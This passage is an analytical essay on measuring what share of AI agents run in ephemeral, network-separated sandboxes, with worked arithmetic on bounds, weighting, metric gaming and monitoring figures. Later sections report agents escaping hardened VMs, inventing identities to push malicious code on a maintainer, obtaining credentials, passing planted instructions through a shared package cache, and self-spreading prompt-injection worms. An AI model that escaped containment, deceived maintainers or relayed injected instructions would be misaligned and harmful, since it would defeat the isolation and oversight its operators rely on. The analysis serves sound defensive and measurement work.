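The share also depends on the population, meaning the agents counted in the denominator. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares employees' working hours with "interactive" agent hours. If the population is limited to interactive agents, the isolated share could differ greatly from one that also includes agents running unattended.

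Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* counts how many Claude Code sessions each user has active in the same interval, over a rolling 30 days. It finds that 84% of users peak at one or two agents, and notes that its data cover only one tool. Because the 84% is a share of users, it can't be used as a share of agents. If those users averaged 1.5 agents each and the other 16% ran eight each, the smaller group would account for about half of all agents.

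Perhaps no single company can see the whole population of agents. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) explains that customers can let Anthropic host everything, host only the sandboxes themselves, or host the entire service, including the harness and the session history. In the last case, they can also send their model requests through another cloud provider or their own gateway. Anthropic tells customers who run the sandboxes that it cannot see what their software does with a session's content after delivery. Anthropic could calculate what share of the agents it hosts are isolated, but for "all agents that use Claude" it would have to classify a large and growing group as unknown.

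The period should be long enough to include the company's usual range of work. A month is a good default, since a single day can miss a large batch of tests or fall on a weekend when the laptops are shut. An agent that was already running when the period began contributes only its hours within the period.

### Applying the pass marks

To measure a share, an operator needs rules for "ephemeral" and "network-separated" that give the same result whoever applies them. A product's name isn't enough to classify a session. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that users of Claude Code's cloud sessions can choose whether an environment has network access, so two sessions of the same product can be classified differently. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes from the company Daytona that suit either a quick burst of work or hours of it, and that a user can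 pause and restore with everything intact. Knowing that an agent runs in a sandbox therefore isn't enough to tell whether its environment is ephemeral.

Machine records can also be misleading. In *The box an agent runs in*, Adwankar inspected a Claude Code cloud session from the inside and found that the host shuts down an idle microVM but keeps its disk, then attaches the disk to a new microVM when the user returns. An operator who counted microVMs would record several short-lived machines instead of one session that was paused and resumed. That session counts as ephemeral only if the host deletes the disk at the end.

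A session should qualify only if a record shows that this deletion was completed. Anthropic warns that a worker program normally removes its copy of an agent's stored memory at the end of a session, but leaves the copy behind if it exits without running its clean-up. Agents that are still running can't meet this requirement yet because their environments haven't been destroyed. It is better for the operator to label them provisional and correct the figure later than to count only finished sessions, which would leave the longest-running agents out of the total.

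### Two percentages don't make a third

Suppose a company reports that 80% of its agent activity is ephemeral and 70% is network-separated. The share that is both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Multiplying the two figures gives 56%, which is correct only if the two properties are independent.

The share of agent-hours spent in ephemeral environments (*E*) and the share spent in network-separated ones (*N*) only set limits on the share with both properties. That share lies between *E* + *N* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *E* and *N*. For example, suppose 20 of 100 agent-hours are not ephemeral and 30 are not network-separated. If the 20 are all among the 30, then 70 hours have both properties. If the two groups don't overlap, 50 hours do. When *E* and *N* are both 50%, the share with both could be zero.

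Real data can fall near either end of the possible range. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 disclosed failures and security tests of AI agents, records whether the agent itself acted (380 cases) and whether the system was a generative one (441 cases). Given only those totals, between 334 and 380 cases could have both properties. The actual number is 336, near the minimum.

The overlap between ephemeral and network-separated environments could be large, because a company that destroys environments after use may also restrict their network access. It could also be small, if the network-separated machines are old servers that nobody rebuilds and the short-lived containers have open internet access. To find out, the company can classify each session on both properties, then publish how much activity is both ephemeral and network-separated, only ephemeral, only network-separated,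 or neither.

### When some answers are missing

An accurate inventory will list some environments as untested. Suppose 60% of activity is confirmed isolated, 25% is confirmed not isolated and 15% is unknown. The share is 60% if none of the unknown activity is isolated and 75% if all of it is, so the company should publish "60% to 75%".

Leaving out the unknowns would give 60/85, or 71%. This assumes that the unknown environments resemble the known ones, but they are probably worse, since unchecked environments were often set up carelessly.

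Surveys of agents often have missing answers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 111 gave the stage their agent had reached. Of those 111, 82% said it was in production or a pilot. The share among all 306 could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the 195 missing answers, although some of those practitioners may have had no stage to report.

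Testing a random sample of the unknown environments narrows the range with little work. Suppose the company samples 100 of them, in proportion to their activity, and finds that 40 are isolated. The overall estimate is then 60% + 0.4 × 15%, or 66%. The sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way for the unknown part, but only about 1.5 points for the whole.

These bounds cover only activity that the company knows about. If agents missing from the inventory add another 10% to the total and none of them are isolated, the lower bound falls from 60% to about 55%. Every agent has to call a model, so the company can look for missing agents by comparing its inventory with its bills and network records for model use. If a department pays for ten times as many model requests as its listed agents could make, it probably has unlisted agents.

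### Should riskier agents count for more?

If every weight is 1, an hour spent fixing invoices in a test project counts the same as an hour with control of a live payment system. Anthropic says that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed much more widely than one that can write to production systems. Weights could reflect this difference in how much damage an agent can do.

Nobody knows what the weights should be, and the choice can greatly change the result. In the example, weights of 1 for sandbox agents, 2 for laptop agents and 5 for server agents lower the isolated share from 19% to 5%. Weights of 1, 5 and 50 lower it to 0.6%. Both sets put the groups in the same order, and it would be hard to show that either is wrong.

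Weighting by blast radius also counts isolation twice. Moving an agent into a sealed sandbox reduces what it can reach, so its weight falls just as it starts to count in the numerator. If the company moved all its laptop work into isolated sandboxes, a major improvement, the isolated share would rise only from 0.6% to 1.3% with weights of 1, 5 and 50.

Weighting by the model's capability avoids this, because the model is the same wherever its commands run. It also makes sense because a model that can find unknown software flaws is harder to contain in a sandbox. But capability scores don't measure danger, and a model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as hard to contain.

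It is better to leave the weights at 1 and publish a separate share for each level of access and class of model, so that nobody has to agree on a weight. If the server agents in the example are the only ones that can change production systems, the company would report that none of the 4,800 agent-hours with production access were isolated, which is much more informative than 0.6%.

### Raising the number without lowering the risk

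If a company sets a target for the isolated share, its staff can meet it in ways that leave every dangerous agent exactly where it was. The worked example shows how easily:

| What the company does | Isolated share before | Isolated share after |
|---|---|---|
| Splits each ten-minute sandbox session into ten one-minute sessions | 90% of sessions | 99% of sessions |
| Leaves each sandbox agent idling until two hours have passed | 19% of agent-hours | 74% of agent-hours |
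| Reclassifies the server agents as "automation" and drops them from the inventory | 19% of agent-hours | 48% of agent-hours |

Counting agent-hours prevents the first trick but encourages the second. Filling sandboxes with trivial new work would raise both shares and wouldn't take long. Northflank, which sells sandboxes, reports that it had 100,000 running at once within 24 seconds in a June 2026 test.

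Staff can also loosen the criteria for passing. An allowlist that grows from three sites to 300 may still count as an allowlist. A team can destroy its machines every hour but keep everything that used to persist on them in a shared folder. None of this requires bad faith. Splitting long jobs into short ones may be good engineering, and a team might never have thought of its overnight scripts as agents.

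A simple safeguard is to publish the amount of non-isolated activity alongside the share. In the example, this is 6,400 agent-hours a day. Splitting, idling and adding trivial work don't change it. It falls only if the company moves agents into isolation, runs fewer non-isolated agents, leaves some out of the count or changes a definition. Publishing the population and the pass marks makes omissions and changed definitions easier to spot.

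### What to publish with the figure

People tend to lose track of a percentage's unit when they repeat it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces how a widely shared post turned this into a claim about 80% of the company's engineers. An isolated share is at least as easy to misreport, because companies already report agent activity in several units. Anthropic's economic researchers use shares of sessions, Wilmers and colleagues use hours, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares internal agent use with the cost of human labour.

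The table lists the minimum facts to publish with any isolated share. Its entries describe the example company, with details invented where needed.

| Fact | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as one agent | A controller and its sub-agents together; it fails if any environment it uses fails |
| Population, with exclusions | All agents that staff or schedules start on company machines; excludes agents run by suppliers |
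| Period | One working day, midnight to midnight |
| Unit and totals | 1,500 of 7,900 agent-hours (19%), with waiting time included; 9,000 of 10,000 sessions (90%) |
| Pass mark for ephemeral | Logs show that the machine and its disk were deleted when the session ended |
| Pass mark for network-separated | The only connection is to a read-only package service that has no outside access |
| Overlap of the two conditions | Both: 1,500 agent-hours; one only: 0; neither: 6,400 |
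| Unknowns | None in the inventory; model bills suggest up to 5% more activity than it lists |
| Evidence | Connection test at every start; outside audit of 200 sandboxes, no failures |
| Breakdown by access | With production access: 0 of 4,800 agent-hours isolated |
| Changes since the last figure | Waiting time now counts; the old rule would have given 43% |
| Information withheld | The names of the production systems; this does not affect the share |

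*The Agent Incident Registry* follows much of this practice for its own subject. It states that it counts registry records, not articles or victims, and gives its results for four named populations so that readers can see how much the choice of population affects them.

Outsiders also need a way to check the figure. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean-language commentary on Anthropic's measurements of its own AI development, lists what outsiders would need to check each measurement. For the division of computing power, Park asks for the category definitions and a rerun of the classification on a random subsample. Both would work for an isolated share. An auditor could apply the published pass marks to a few hundred randomly chosen sessions and see whether the classifications match. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough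 internal access to verify metrics of this kind.

Companies will want to withhold some details, since a full list of what each sandbox can contact would help an attacker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how to handle this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

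## What published figures say about the share

About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to measurements the company published on 17 September. That figure could be the denominator for the share of agents that run in isolated environments, but a count of the isolated agents is harder to find.

### What Anthropic measured

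*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Park's Korean-language commentary, reports that monitors covered 100% of the actions of Anthropic's internal agents that month, the system blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. None of these figures is the share of agents in environments that are both ephemeral and network-separated. That share is unconfirmed for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as is any breakdown of the machines that the 30,000 agents run on.

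The 100% is the proportion of agent actions that pass through a monitor, and it doesn't measure containment. An agent with a monitor counts as covered even if it runs on a laptop with open internet access, and an agent without one counts as uncovered even if it runs in a sealed sandbox. Monitoring lowers the probability of a serious failure, while isolation reduces the damage a failure can do, so a company could have 100% coverage with almost any level of isolation. Full coverage also doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. Park notes that outsiders would need the detection rate on known cases and an independent attempt to get past the monitors to judge that.

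Rough arithmetic suggests that people see very little of this activity. If 30,000 agents was typical throughout the week, they ran for about 5 million hours, and the roughly 50 human reviews amount to one per 100,000 agent-hours. People probably didn't review most of the blocked actions. If the 0.002% is a share of all actions, 50 blocks a week would imply only 2.5 million actions, or one per agent every two hours. Agents usually act far more often than that, so there were probably far more than 50 blocks. With so few human reviews, it matters a good deal what an agent could reach if the automatic monitor missed something.

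Anthropic's other measurements concern the pace of its research. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the portion used for AI-led work.

Computing power might also be a good unit for measuring an isolated share. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But combining a July share of computing power with an August count of agents doesn't produce a useful figure.

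### Agents outside the count

The 30,000 covers a single platform, and agents were probably running elsewhere too, so the company's total was probably higher. On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. That excludes some use, so the 100% presumably describes a narrower population, perhaps the one platform, or a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests employees could still do so.

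August was also an unusual month to measure because Anthropic had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.) It had since resumed most of this training, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an improved monitor. If the agents in the paused environments would normally run in sandboxes on the same platform, their absence would make the isolated share for August lower than usual, even though no work had moved to less isolated machines.

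Even a complete count would leave some agents hard to classify. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database while reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If each agent counts separately, all 1,000 fail the test for network separation, because one environment can write to the database and another can read from it. If the team counts as one system, the database is part of its workspace, and the system might pass. On a platform with 30,000 agents, this choice alone could move the share by about three percentage points.

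eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* also reports that Anthropic blocks traffic leaving its computing clusters by default. Agents that run on those clusters should therefore have some network separation, unless an exception or a shared service gives them another way out. But the policy doesn't determine whether the machines are destroyed after each task. Even if 95% of the agents were network-separated, the share that were also ephemeral could be anywhere from zero to 95% of all agents.

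Anthropic has published a general rating of the remaining risk but not, in these documents, one for its less isolated agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the report's section on chemical and biological risks, Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in a classifier for eleven months. This is a reason for caution about a coverage figure of 100%, because a company can only account for the gaps it knows about.

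In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's "low" rating. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They worked only from the risk report, so their agreement provides no independent evidence about where the agents run.

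Anthropic's later measurements concern the pace of AI development, which is a separate problem from containing the agents that developers already have. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss on 4 December. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers pace their work using limits based partly on this measure, and Kaplan weighs the advantages and drawbacks of that proposal.

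### A survey of 68 users

The survey behind SideKernel, the Mac sandbox, asked directly about isolation. Of its 80 respondents, 68 used AI coding agents. Prasakis asked those 68 whether they had used "an isolation environment" for their agents:

| Answer | Respondents | Share of the 68 users |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, currently | 26 | 38.2% |
| Yes, but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never | 35 | 51.5% |

This is the basis for his statement that fewer than 40% of users run their agents in a sandbox. If the 68 had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

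1.96 × √(0.382 × 0.618 / 68) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 50%. So "fewer than 40%" describes the respondents, and even a perfectly drawn sample of this size couldn't establish it for users in general.

Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and course forums and Slack channels at Georgia Tech, where he was studying, so the sample was far from random. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Agent users made up 85% of the whole sample, compared with 59% of developers in the Stack Overflow follow-up of April 2026, though the two surveys may have defined agents differently.

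Prasakis thinks that real adoption is probably well below 38%. It is reasonable to expect a lower figure. As an illustration, if 60% of the cybersecurity workers used a sandbox, about 27% of the other respondents must have used one to give the overall result. If cybersecurity workers make up 5% of all agent users, the corrected share would be about 29%.

But the 60% and the 5% are invented, and people who answer a fellow student's survey about sandboxes may differ from other developers in ways unrelated to their jobs. No one can calculate the true error from these data. Surveying a thousand people would reduce the margin of error to three percentage points, but a thousand people from the same networks would be just as unrepresentative.

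The share also depends heavily on what counts as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used an isolation environment gave as one reason that their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all seven were using it, the share of sandbox users rises from 38% to 49%. Some may not have been, since Claude Code, by far the most common agent in the survey with 59 users, has its sandbox off by default. Other respondents may have sent work to a cloud agent, which runs commands in a remote sandbox, without counting this as an isolation environment.

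On the other hand, running "in a sandbox" is a much weaker condition than running in an environment that is both ephemeral and network-separated. Of the 26 current users, who could name more than one tool, twelve used Docker Sandboxes, nine a full virtual machine, seven Nono, and two a separate computer. Nono applies operating-system rules to a process on the user's own machine, where the project and everything else persist. A full virtual machine ordinarily keeps its disk until somebody deletes it. In Prasakis's test, Docker Sandboxes kept installed packages across restarts. A separate computer, such as a Mac Mini reserved for AI, is persistent almost by definition.

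Some of these users may destroy their environments after every task and allow no unapproved connections, but the survey's published questions don't cover either point. The number of users whose agents were really isolated could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 26.

Finally, the survey counts people, so the same 26 answers are consistent with very different shares of sessions or agents. A person who uses a sandbox may not use it for everything. If the 26 use a sandbox for one session in five, and everybody runs the same number of sessions, only about 8% of sessions are sandboxed. But sandbox users might run more agents, since they can leave them unattended with less worry. If they run four times as many as the others, and always in a sandbox, 71% of agents are sandboxed.

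### Usage data and vendors' counts

Records of what agents do can cover millions of actions and avoid the problem of choosing whom to survey, but they still have to include the relevant information. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about a study by Anthropic, reports that 80% of the tool calls made through Anthropic's API had some safeguard and 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

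The safeguards include permissions and human approval, so an agent on a laptop that asks its user before running a command would qualify. People readily approve such requests, so this is weak evidence of protection, and it isn't evidence of isolation. The 0.8% figure could also mislead as a measure of danger, because reading a password file leaves the machine unchanged but exposes the password, which can't be undone for its owner.

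Companies that sell sandboxes publish large numbers, but these are counts of sandboxes rather than the share of agents that run in them. CoreWeave quotes a researcher at IBM whose training runs start thousands of sandboxes in parallel at each step. Northflank reported running 100,000 at once in its June test. Calculating a share would also require knowing how many agents the same customers run on laptops and persistent servers, which a sandbox vendor usually can't see.

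Training also creates a very large number of sandboxes, but they may not account for much activity. If one training step starts 4,000 sandboxes that last five minutes each, they contribute about 333 agent-hours, about as many as 14 agents running for a full day. A count of sandboxes would include 4,000 from the training step but only 14 from those agents. Some sandboxes also contain no agent, because researchers use them to run tests and grade finished work.

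A sandbox sold for agents isn't necessarily ephemeral or network-separated. Some keep their state, such as Daytona's, which Anthropic says the sales-software company Clay uses for an agent that builds and monitors workflows. Customers who run their own sandboxes for Claude's hosted agents are responsible for restricting outbound traffic. Anthropic doesn't inspect or verify the images they use, so it could count all of these sandboxes without knowing how many were network-separated.

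The ephemeral share can sometimes be inferred from a product's design without a survey. Anthropic gives each claude.ai session a new file system, so 100% of the sessions in which Claude runs code there should be ephemeral. The network rules need a separate check. Estimating the share for all Claude agents would also require knowing how much of their activity takes place in claude.ai.

### Which figures can be compared

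The table lists the main figures. Several cover different populations, mostly in different units, so they are not competing estimates of the same share, even though they look like it.

| Source and figure | Population | Unit | Definition | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 30,000 | Agents on its most-used internal platform | Agents active at once | Active, in any environment | August 2026 | Company's own count |
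| Anthropic: 100% | Internal agents within its oversight system | Agent actions | Passed through a monitor | August 2026 | Company's own measurement |
| Martin: 1,000 | One team working on a proof | Agents | Members of a team with a shared database | Published November 2026 | Developers' account |
| Prasakis: 38% | 68 coding-agent users, mostly from his own networks | People | Currently use "an isolation environment" | 2026 | Informal online survey |
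| gu-log: 80% | Agents that use Anthropic's API | Tool calls | Had some safeguard, including human approval | Published February 2026 | Blog summary of Anthropic's usage study |
| CoreWeave: thousands | One customer's training runs | Sandboxes per training step | Separate container image and resource limits | Undated | Customer's statement on a vendor's page |
| Northflank: 100,000 | One vendor's test | Sandboxes at once | Running, with or without an agent | June 2026 | Vendor's own test |

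Comparisons within one source are the safest. Among Prasakis's respondents, 7 of the 33 who had ever used an isolation environment had stopped, or about one in five. That describes this group fairly, but 33 people are too few to estimate precisely how many users give up. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 could also be compared with a later count from the same platform, if the company kept the same definition of an active agent and said whether it was reporting a peak or an average.

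Almost no figures can be compared across rows. Anthropic's 100% concerns monitoring and Prasakis's 38% concerns sandboxes, so they don't show that Anthropic isolates its agents better than ordinary developers do. The 80% and the 38% don't show that safeguards are twice as common as sandboxes, because the 80% is a share of tool calls, and a few heavy users can account for most of those. Dividing Northflank's 100,000 sandboxes by Anthropic's 30,000 agents doesn't give a valid isolated share, since the result would be more than 300%.

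Anthropic could supply much of the missing data with little effort. The outside evaluators it plans to host could pick 400 running agents at random times over a month and classify each one's environment against published criteria. Their estimate would usually fall within five percentage points of the real share, even if that share were 50%, where sampling error is greatest. The result would be a share of agent-hours, because agents that run for longer are more likely to be picked.

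## Whether a higher share means less risk

Suppose those outside evaluators found that 50% of a company's agent activity was isolated, and a year later found 90%. Most people would conclude that the company had become safer. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Serious harm has to pass through the execution environment, where isolation can stop it.
2. Isolation holds against the agents inside it.
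3. The agents that the company moved into isolation are among those that could do the most harm.
4. Isolated agents can still do their work, so nobody hands their old access back.

If all four are true, raising the share lowers expected harm. They don't have to be completely true, since a sandbox that prevents half the harm is still worth having. But if any one of them fails badly enough, the company can have a much higher share and about the same risk.

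### Harm that isolation lets through

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists recent incidents involving agents and observes that in most of them the agent used network access it already had, rather than escaping from a sandbox. It had that access because the task required it or because somebody had misconfigured the environment. In one case from August 2026, a consumer's agent noticed that a gym's booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and cancelled a stranger's without being told to. A sandbox would not have prevented this if its allowlist included the gym's website.

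An agent can also run commands outside the machine it was given. Willison asked Claude to try out a sandbox product from a Claude Code cloud session. The session's machine couldn't run the product, so Claude ran the tests on GitHub's machines instead. This did no harm, but an inventory that listed only the session's machine would have left out GitHub's.

The incidents caused by accidental connections support stricter isolation. In the gym case, however, the agent needed the booking service and a careful operator would have approved access to it, so only narrower permissions or better checks at the service itself could have stopped the request.

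Output is harder to deal with because it has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Suppose the invoice agent, working in a perfectly sealed microVM, corrects the date but also changes the bank account number that the program prints. The developer accepts the change, and a month later customers' payments are going to a stranger's account. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran a file that the agent had written inside it.

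Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, has the same limit. It runs more and more of the installation process in a sandbox, but its maintainers warn that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Sandboxing*). Once installed, a program runs with the user's privileges. A single bad release can also reach many users. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with a prompt injection and ended with a rogue copy of the OpenClaw agent on thousands of computers, with full access to each and without the owners' consent.

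Isolation makes an agent's output easier to check. An agent on a laptop might run hundreds of commands, any of which could do damage immediately, while an agent in a sealed sandbox produces one set of changes that somebody can inspect before using them. Inspection sometimes works even when the reviewer is under pressure. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) describes the most serious case from AISI's hacking exercise, in which an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

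Running an agent's output to check it can expose the checker's own systems, however. When Claude published malicious software during one of the Irregular exercises, automated scanners got it removed within about an hour. By then a security company that routinely installs new packages to look for malware had run it, according to Willison, and Claude had obtained credentials from that company. Anyone who tests an agent's output this way needs an isolated environment for the test too.

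Running a higher share of agents in isolation doesn't reduce the amount of bad output. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 changes a week, one of which is harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. About five harmful changes a year get through, whether the agents work in sandboxes or on laptops. If the company then runs twice as many agents because sandboxed ones need less supervision, about ten a year get through.

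### Sandboxes that fail together

In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes that doing so "won't work." He quotes a test of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber by the security firm Trail of Bits. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills because the machine exposes too much code to attack, including the code that supports a display.

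"Off-the-shelf" matters here because Firecracker leaves out most of a normal virtual machine's devices for this reason. But hardening doesn't prevent every escape, since OpenAI's test agents later got out of hardened virtual machines.

Sandboxes can also fail because of known flaws. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that even a downloadable model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with the right harness, and that people were surprised only because they expected OpenAI's sandboxes to be better.

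Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the security engineers who blame carelessness and the safety researchers who blame the models. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling stronger agents will take new research, usable tools and companies that adopt them. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

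Isolation that holds against this year's models may not hold against next year's, so a company could keep 90% of its agents in isolated environments and still become less safe.

A high share also tends to mean many copies of the same sandbox. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, an average of one fails per year. If they can fail only through a flaw they all share, there is a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. That also averages one failure per year, so the expected harm is the same if each failure does the same amount of harm, regardless of how many others fail.

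It probably doesn't simply add up. Agents that get out together can help each other, and the people responding can deal with only so many at once. As an illustration, suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agents out at the same time. The expected harm is then proportional to the average of that square:

- with independent failures, about 2;
- with one shared flaw, 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000.

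The shared flaw makes the expected harm about 500 times as high. It also makes a clean record less reassuring, because such a company would see no failures in 999 years out of 1,000.

Using several different sandboxes would limit the damage from any one flaw, but it may not reduce the overall risk. The company would have more designs to maintain, and an agent would have more possible ways to escape. With a single design, one patch fixes every copy. A small company is probably better off with one design that it keeps up to date, backed by a separate network control that doesn't share its flaws.

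Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he mostly referees other people's arguments about AI safety, also warns that agents could pass instructions to one another through shared services without any sandbox failing. In a passage that Willison quotes, he describes how OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents left instructions for one another in a shared package cache and acted on the ones they found. He then asks readers to imagine the same thing happening between personal assistants that belong to different people, with email, Slack and shared documents in place of the cache.

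He argues that the result has the ingredients of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Here the worm would be text that takes over an agent and gets it to send the text to other agents. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on prompt injections of this kind, though Green says nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. If a thousand sandboxes can exchange messages, a worm could spread among them even if each would pass inspection on its own.

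Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new agents each affected agent takes over. Suppose each affected assistant writes to 20 other agents and 10% of them obey the planted text. Each affected agent then takes over two more, so a single starting case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round alone. Better protection for the assistants' host machines wouldn't change this, because the text travels in ordinary messages.

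If the operators cut more than half of the recipients off from these channels, each affected agent would take over fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out. A higher share of network-separated agents could protect even the agents that remain connected, much as vaccination protects unvaccinated people. This works only if the newly separated agents used to exchange messages, but assistants that handle email are among the hardest to separate.

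### The easy agents tend to move first

A team with a target for its isolated share will naturally start with agents that run tests on a copy of a project. The team can move each one into a sealed sandbox in an afternoon, and the agent stays almost as useful. Moving an agent that repairs live systems takes months of work because it needs access to those systems, and isolation may make it less useful.

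A hypothetical company has 100 agents. Ten manage its production systems, and each could cause a loss of $1 million. The other 90 have little access, and each could cause a loss of $5,000 outside isolation or $250 inside it. The company isolates 50 of these 90 and none of the ten. Every agent has a 1% chance per year of a failure that causes its full possible loss.

| What the company does | Isolated share | Expected yearly loss, ten production agents | Expected yearly loss, other 90 agents | Total |
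|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | $100,000 | $2,125 | $102,125 |
| Isolates the remaining 40 low-access agents | 90% | $100,000 | $225 | $100,225 |
| Isolates only the ten production agents, which halves their possible loss | 60% | $50,000 | $2,125 | $52,125 |

Raising the share from 50% to 90% lowers the expected loss by less than 2%, because the ten agents still outside account for nearly all of that loss. Isolating those ten instead raises the share by only ten points but lowers the expected loss by 49%, even though the table assumes that isolation works far less well for them because they must keep much of their access. Publishing a separate share for agents with production access would make this problem visible, because that share is zero in the first two rows.

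The number of agents outside isolation can also grow while the isolated share rises. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found nearly 268,000 systems running AI-related products in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. If the number of agents at a company grew by 63%, the isolated share would have to rise from 50% to 69% to keep the number of non-isolated agents from growing.

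Many of the systems Censys found are designed to give AI access to accounts and other applications. More than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, which users can connect to their personal accounts. Nearly 114,000 were installations of n8n, a tool that links agents to other applications, and about 77,000 of those ran versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw. The count doesn't show how many of these systems an attacker could break into, but the access they are designed to provide suggests that the agents left outside isolation are not just the harmless ones.

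Starting with the easy agents has some merit because operators are often wrong about which agents have little access. OpenAI's test agents had no production duties, and their only approved connection led to a package service. Suppose one of the 40 low-access agents in the example had a forgotten production credential on its machine and could cause a loss of $1 million. Moving all 40 into sandboxes without that credential would lower the expected loss by about 11%.

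Moving the first agents into these environments also produces templates, proxies and experience that make it easier to move later ones. But a share that climbs quickly to 90% and then stays there is suspicious, because the last 10% are probably the agents that nobody wanted to restrict.

### How access comes back

Operators face pressure to relax isolation as soon as an agent can't finish a job. The unfinished job is obvious, but the risk added by giving the agent access to one more website or a token for a live database is hard to see.

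Access can grow a great deal this way. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive. It argues that as agents become more useful, more is lost by not deploying them, which strengthens the case for adoption.

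Suppose the company in the example has isolated all 90 low-access agents, then approves a connection that lets one of them change the production systems. That agent's possible loss rises to $1 million, and the company's total expected loss rises to about $110,000, more than the $102,125 when only half its agents were isolated. If the connection is approved and enforced, the agent may still count as isolated, so the company would still report 90%. Even a one-in-five chance of one such exception would cancel the whole benefit of isolating the additional 40 agents.

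Refusing all exceptions is hardly realistic. Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at Perplexity, told Sabin that an "on-off" control can't solve the problem, and his team is developing finer control over what each agent can access. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends credentials that work only for the intended operation, explicit authorisation for destructive actions, and write access that operators can observe and revoke. Docker sells sandboxes, so this advice partly promotes its own products, but it fits the example well. An hour-long permission to restart one server adds far less to the expected loss than a permanent administrator account.

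Narrow permissions can together give an agent broad access. Docker warns that an agent can drift from its task even when each of its thousands of actions looks plausible. Somebody therefore has to review an agent's permissions together, not just one by one.

Exceptions can also shrink over time. Homebrew has run its Mac software builds in a sandbox since 2015, and the version released in September 2026 removed the setting that let users opt out of the Linux sandbox. According to Nesbitt, a Homebrew maintainer, the project offered no replacement. Changes to the sandbox's rules now need a security review. But Homebrew's maintainers control the whole program, while a large company's agents may belong to dozens of teams, each with its own reasons for wanting an exception.

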